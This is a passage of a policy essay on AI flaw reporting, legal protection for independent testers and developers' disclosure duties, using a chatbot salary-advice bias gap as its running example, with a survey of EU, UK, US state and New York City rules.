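*Whisper Leak* (2025) gives the fullest recent account of a disclosure. It describes a security flaw that affected many language-model services. The researchers notified 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined, for various reasons, and several never answered despite repeated follow-ups. The researchers published in November.

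They had advantages that most finders lack. The flaw was technical, they could demonstrate it on request, and Microsoft's security team helped them reach the other companies. Even so, they name only four providers that had fixed it. A tool like FLARE-AI would have saved them much of the work of sending 28 reports, but it couldn't have made the silent companies reply. Piao and colleagues mention a similar earlier case, in which major companies were slow to act on a reported vulnerability in language-processing software.

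Filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organizations can take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). A professional may put up with that, but someone who noticed something odd while preparing for a job interview won't, and existing programs are most likely to miss reports like hers.

### What FLARE-AI has yet to show

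FLARE-AI launched on July 1, 2026, as a demonstration. Zhu and colleagues wrote that it delivered reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them, and that they were still building the other connections. The link to CERT/CC is the clearest sign of adoption since then. Nobody appears to have published how many reports people have filed, how many of them a developer has confirmed, or whether any led to a fix.

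Longpre and colleagues list reporting rates, triage efficiency and coordination quality as subjects for future research. Reporting rates would be fairly easy to study. Researchers could give 200 people the same flaw to report, send half to FLARE-AI and half to the developer's own form, and count how many in each group finish. Engineers who didn't know which form a report came from could then try to reproduce the flaw from each report.

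It is much harder to determine whether more flaws get fixed, because that depends on the companies. A form can give a developer all the information it needs and still have no effect if the developer considers the salary gap acceptable.

### Broad or narrow scope

A narrow scope keeps the number of reports down and lets a company employ reviewers with one kind of expertise. A broad scope lets finders report problems they would otherwise have to file under the wrong category. Longpre and colleagues chose a broad scope for FLARE-AI because they would rather accept a few irrelevant reports than turn away an important one.

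Rumman Chowdhury, who organized Twitter's contest, told Knight that reporting schemes have to cope with a flood of issues, many of them not serious. Routing could make this worse. If a worthless report goes to 12 recipients and each spends half an hour on it, it wastes six hours of staff time. FLARE-AI doesn't pay for reports, which should deter some of the AI-written spam that has overloaded bounty programs.

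Security researchers in the consultation suggested software that recognizes reports with the same meaning, so that small changes in wording don't create new cases. For bias, the software should group matching reports and count them, because repeat reports add evidence.

It seems right for organizations to accept a broad range of flaw reports and then sort them into narrower queues themselves. A person reporting unequal advice can't be expected to know whether it counts as a hazard or a content violation, which the organization can quickly determine.

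### One center or many recipients

A central body could spot patterns, follow up with companies that don't respond, and publish the results. But attackers would want to steal its reports of unfixed flaws, which is why Longpre and colleagues avoided storing reports. That danger hardly applies to reports of biased advice, so the case for a central public record is stronger for bias than for security.

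The center would also need a credible organization behind it, which was Chowdhury's other concern about reporting schemes. A bill in the US Congress, H.R. 9333, could supply one by having the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up a voluntary program for reporting AI flaws, including a national database. *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross, presents NIST's existing database of software vulnerabilities as the model. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. If Congress doesn't enact it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

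The bill defines a flaw in almost the same words as Longpre and colleagues, some of whom were consulted on the bill. The definition requires neither malicious intent nor actual harm, so the salary gap would fit. But the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) leaves NIST to decide which flaws qualify for the database, and names only two categories, security and safety. The sponsors' announcement also emphasizes vulnerabilities that developers disclose in their own models, and a database built on that emphasis could easily leave out bias.

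### Deadlines, and flaws with no fix

Deadlines for publishing security flaws vary. CERT/CC settled on 45 days in 2000. Cattell and colleagues describe 90 days as standard and give the example of researchers who waited that long after telling OpenAI about a flaw in ChatGPT. *Whisper Leak* gave companies about five months. A 45-day limit would have expired before Mistral and Microsoft had finished their repairs, but the longer wait did not help the companies that never replied or their users.

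The clearest policy for flaws that aren't security holes is the August 2026 *Responsible Disclosure Policy* from Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Transluce generally gives developers at most 60 days' notice of a security vulnerability, with extensions by agreement for those making a real effort. This rule applies only where a specific technical fix exists. For "behavioral flaws", such as flattery, manipulation and hate speech, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer at all. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public or merely stop people from choosing a safer product.

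By these tests, the salary report needs only a short delay, long enough for the developer to rerun the 400 pairs. But when delays are decided case by case, a finder who depends on a developer for access may keep justifying further delay. A fixed date for publishing the finding, with discretion only over technical details, would make this harder.

Cattell and colleagues would let developers list flaws with no known repair in the model card, separating those that nobody can fix from those that may take years. Listing them is honest and saves finders from reporting what the developer already knows. But it also gives developers a tempting way to dismiss reports, because the card's scope may exclude any known problem that the developer has no "intent or ability" to resolve within a year. For example, a developer could write that its chatbot may reflect social biases and then reject the salary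 report as out of scope.

To prevent this, a listing should have to state the size of the flaw and when it was last measured. A woman deciding how much to ask for can use "suggests about $4,000 less to women, as of March," but not "may reflect social biases." The figure and date also let the next finder report that the gap has grown.

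## Legal protection for testers and legal duties for developers

A job seeker who runs 800 conversations with a chatbot to document a salary gap may break its terms of service before she reports anything. Longpre and Appel warn that terms may ban "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and that a broad reading of these bans can deter people from looking for flaws. Someone who tries to get a chatbot to make racist remarks will usually break the usage policy too, because developers generally forbid requests for hateful content, whatever the reason.

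### Bans and lawsuits

The most likely penalty for testers is an account ban. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reviewed the policies of seven AI companies. They knew of people who had lost accounts while doing public interest research at four of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney). Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended the most. It repeatedly banned Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who had shown that its model had a "visual plagiarism problem". Suspensions without refunds can quickly cost a tester hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney also blocks credit cards and email addresses, which makes it hard to open a new account. Only Google and Inflection gave users any explanation of how they enforced their policies, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to offer an appeal.

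The risk of a ban influences what people study. Some researchers chose milder tests, or tested text instead of images. Many worked on Meta's Llama models, which they could download and test without an account. These observations come from informal conversations among people already doing this research, so they leave out anyone the terms had scared off completely. The participants were also campaigning for change.

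A lawsuit is less likely but would cost a tester far more. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorization. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets a company sue someone who bypasses a technical lock on its copyrighted work. Some violations of either law are crimes. The researchers Longpre and colleagues describe as legal targets worked in conventional security, not AI. Their nearest AI example is OpenAI's allegation, in its defense against the New York Times's copyright suit, that the newspaper hacked ChatGPT to get its evidence.

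Bias testers have some legal protection. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to test for discrimination. A federal court concluded that merely breaking a website's terms of service is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). But other courts don't have to follow that ruling, and a company can still sue for breach of contract, a risk that may deter a student without a lawyer.

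### The Copyright Office's decision

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from section 1201, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. In the round that ended in October 2024, petitioners asked for an exemption for research on harmful output from generative AI, including biased output. According to the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), opponents said that the wording was so broad it could cover Blu-ray players, and that the petitioners had not shown which digital locks they needed to get past. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, supported an exemption, although it thought section 1201 didn't apply to most of the research the petitioners described.

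The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the exemption because she thought it would not solve the researchers' problem. The main obstacle was the platforms' control over their own services, since a company can close a researcher's account even if copyright law permits the research. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office, quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), said the refusal was not a statement about the policy behind the research. The Librarian accepted the recommendation and agreed that Congress and regulators should give the subject more attention.

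Perlmutter's reasoning helps testers a little, because it implies that copyright law is not what stops most of this work. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that researchers still have no exemption, and that breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security is probably still illegal. An older exemption for security research covers only security flaws and vulnerabilities, and it requires the owner's authorization when the program runs on somebody else's computer, as a hosted chatbot always does.

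### The safe harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue good-faith testers who follow its disclosure rules. It treats their work as authorized under the CFAA, makes no claim under section 1201, and waives any terms of service that conflict with the research. Under a technical safe harbor, it also makes reasonable efforts not to ban them, and restores the accounts of good-faith researchers it has penalized. In return, testers stay within scope, respect other people's privacy, and promptly report any vulnerability. They also keep the details confidential for any period they have agreed to, usually 90 days.

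The technical promise is harder to keep, because a researcher's prompts can look like an attacker's. The proposal includes two ways to tell researchers from attackers. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers, give them traceable access keys and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for academics who study Meta's social media data. Or the developer could keep control of access but offer appeals, with published criteria and outcomes. Vetting suits academics, but the job seeker has no university to vouch for her, so she would depend on the appeal.

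The legal protection that Anthropic and Meta promised testers in 2024 had a serious weakness, because each company reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith. Testers cannot rely on protection that a company can withdraw when a report of bias embarrasses it. The 2025 paper that Longpre and Appel summarize proposes a better rule, under which a company would take no legal action unless it had evidence that the tester had broken its rules.

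Some companies have given testers partial protection. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, though Longpre and colleagues thought the wording left it somewhat unclear what was protected. IBM (2025) published a policy that covers only security flaws. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Anthropic's disclosure policy defines good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, which does not clearly include measuring a salary gap.

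HackerOne (2026) made the broadest offer in January, when it introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research. Customers that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI testing as authorized, not take legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support the researcher if somebody else sues. HackerOne lists well-known customers in its announcement, including Anthropic, but doesn't say whether any of them has adopted the safe harbor. The protection covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If the job seeker tests a chatbot inside a recruitment site, a promise from the model's developer doesn't stop the site's owner from suing her.

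Governments have done less to protect testers. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would not charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. Cohen and Sherrets write in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that the company has urged the department to extend this protection to AI research. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the existing policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Research on subjects like bias is the most likely to fall outside the policy.

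### Cover for bad actors

The main objection to a safe harbor is that anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on a later review of what the person did. A person who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would get no protection. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* similarly excludes research done for extortion.

This answer works well for lawsuits, since a company can wait for the facts before it sues. It works less well for bans, because a developer that sees someone asking for help with a weapon has to act at once. Correcting mistaken bans later takes staff time. Suppose a developer closes 10,000 accounts in a month for trying to get around its safeguards, and 100 of them belong to genuine researchers. If all 100 appeal and 5% of the others falsely claim to be researchers, the staff receive 595 appeals, 495 of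 them false. Checking them at half an hour each takes about 300 hours. A large developer has enough staff for that, and it can keep the accounts closed in the meantime, so a false claim works only if it fools the reviewer.

Bans probably deter honest researchers more than attackers, because researchers need a stable account and will publish under their real names, while attackers can use a false name or a downloaded model.

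Another doubt is whether a safe harbor would change much. Longpre and colleagues themselves say that OpenAI often enforced its policy loosely, and they give no example of an AI developer suing an independent tester. But if companies rarely intend to punish good-faith testing, they give up little by promising not to. A voluntary promise still depends on the company's willingness to keep it. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, want government backing partly for this reason. They note that Congress already encourages companies to protect security researchers, but doesn't encourage them to protect people who study AI safety.

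The case for a safe harbor is strongest for bias testing. Asking a model paired questions about salaries doesn't teach anyone how to misuse it, so a developer could allow automated tests of a few thousand ordinary conversations with almost no risk. Tests that require the model to produce dangerous output need more control over who runs them.

### Testing for child sexual abuse imagery

Child sexual abuse imagery is a special case because the output is itself illegal. To prove that a model can produce it, a tester would normally have to produce it, which may be a crime whatever the motive. A company's safe harbor waives only the company's own right to sue, so the tester could still be prosecuted. Sending the evidence to the developer could be another offense. For FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that only the AI Incident Database gave finders any guidance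 on such material.

Developers have the same problem. David Hanson, a British Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies "are legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test for this ability. Not testing is also risky. Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues warn in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) that developers, researchers and company representatives who provide a generative model can face legal risk over what its users create. Goger works for a Bavarian office that prosecutes cybercrime.

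The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026). That was up from 13 in 2024, based on the percentage increase the factsheet reports.

The UK has now legislated for authorized testing. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on April 29, makes it an offense to make, possess or supply a tool built or adapted to create this imagery, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offense has defenses for work to prevent or investigate crime, for the intelligence services, and for Ofcom, the communications regulator. A separate power lets ministers create a defense for people they authorize to test AI systems. According to Hanson's letter, this power extends to extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and text such as advice on grooming.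 The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

The new law did not protect anyone immediately. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that only some of its provisions took effect on June 29. The offense for image generators was still not in force in August. The testing defense also requires regulations, which Parliament has to approve. Even then, it will protect only people whom ministers have authorized, so an academic who tests a model without permission will still risk prosecution.

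That restriction is reasonable here, although it would be excessive for bias testing. A safe harbor open to anyone would give offenders an excuse for possessing the images, and a short list of authorized testers can do most of the testing needed. But a short list also lets the government decide which models get independent scrutiny, so the list should include testers who don't depend on the developers.

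Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford proposes that the US Congress let companies test their models for child sexual abuse material without fear of prosecution (Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). In January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok had produced sexualized images of people without their consent, she called for immediate hearings. In her op-ed, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she argues that current law doesn't properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, and that this frightens companies away from testing.

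### What the European Union requires

Legislators have been more willing to require developers to test their models than to protect outsiders who test them. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce the systemic risks they find, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties began on August 2, 2025, and since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

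Article 55 doesn't require outsiders to do the testing, but companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused.

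The code also contains something close to a safe harbor. Signatories promise to give some independent evaluators free access after release, and not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing or for publishing the results. In return, evaluators must protect user data, avoid disrupting the service and follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. This is better than the contracts described earlier, under which an invited tester needs the developer's written approval to publish. However, it protects only evaluators to whom the company has given access, so it would not cover a job seeker who gathers evidence independently.

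Bias is only a small part of these rules. The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Early drafts also listed large-scale discrimination, but the final version leaves it to companies to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks. A salary gap in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could qualify as a systemic risk, but a company can decide that it doesn't.

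Article 73 gives bias more weight. It requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, including hiring software, to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner if somebody has died or critical infrastructure has failed. Serious incidents include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination counts even if nobody is physically hurt. But in 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, so the reporting duty has little effect on those systems until then.

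The 15-day deadline also works poorly for bias. A company soon hears about it when a machine injures someone, but if it never compares how its software treats men and women, it may never learn of a gap and so has nothing to report. An outsider could start the 15-day period by sending the company a well-documented audit, which adds to the value of protecting outsiders.

### American state laws and the Paris Call

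Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model's catastrophic risks. These developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Unusually, the state must give the public a way to report such incidents too. The law's whistleblower protections cover employees but not outside finders.

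SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping control. If a chatbot's advice cost 250,000 women $4,000 each, their losses would total $1 billion but fall outside this definition, because they would come from many separate conversations and involve none of the listed causes.

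New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows California's approach but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits should make it harder for developers to go without outside review, but auditors will not necessarily compare the advice that men and women receive.

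Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, also made voluntary commitments by signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no common risk limits or deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

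| Rule | Timing | Main requirement | Does bias count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Adversarial testing and incident reports | Only if it is a systemic risk or a serious breach of rights |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | High-risk rules for hiring start in December 2027 | Incident reports, usually within 15 days | Yes, if it breaches laws that protect fundamental rights |
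| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Safety framework; incident reports within 15 days | No, only catastrophic harm |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | No, only catastrophic harm |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027; audits from 2028 | Annual independent audits | No, it focuses on catastrophic harm |
| Paris Call | Signed in November 2026; voluntary | Outside testing "where appropriate" | Signatories decide |

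Ordinary discrimination law still applies in all of these places. Since January 2026, Illinois has also banned employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups. But a ban on discrimination doesn't require a chatbot's developer to look for it, and a woman who gets worse advice than a man would has no easy way to find out.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

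The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group, and for combinations of the two, by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.21/0.30, or 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, though a rejected candidate might use the figure in a discrimination lawsuit.

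Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). Nearly all of the published ratios were above 0.8.

An employer largely decides for itself whether its tool is covered, so the low numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can say that its recruiters make the decisions and the software only advises them. A missing audit may therefore mean that the employer uses no such tool, has an exempt tool or is ignoring the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. Wright, Muenster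 and colleagues call this "null compliance".

The same discretion makes the good ratios hard to interpret. An employer that sees a ratio of 0.6 can change how it uses the tool so that the law no longer applies, or not publish the audit. The published audits would then look reassuring even if many tools were biased.

The penalties could have been large enough to prevent this. They are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of illegal use counts separately, so a full year could cost about $547,000. But penalties deter employers only if they expect enforcement. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for enforcement. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while state auditors examined the same companies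 and found at least 17 potential violations. The auditors also made test calls to the city's help line, and three quarters were misdirected.

The total of two complaints in two years may reflect the design of the law more than employers' conduct. Candidates can't complain about a tool they don't know about, and an employer that skips the audit will probably skip the notice too. The state's findings suggest that inspectors who actively looked for violations would find many more, but they would still have to argue with employers about which tools the law covers.

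The city could remove much of that uncertainty by requiring every large employer to declare which tools it uses and, if it claims an exemption, why. It could also put part of the duty on the companies that sell the software, since one audit of a widely used tool would help candidates at hundreds of employers. Outsiders would need access to the software to check the results. Sending 400 pairs of invented résumés to a real employer wastes recruiters' time and may break the site's terms. If the vendor had to provide a test copy and could not sue over the results, a university or a civil rights group could calculate the ratios itself, even if no employer had declared that it uses the tool.
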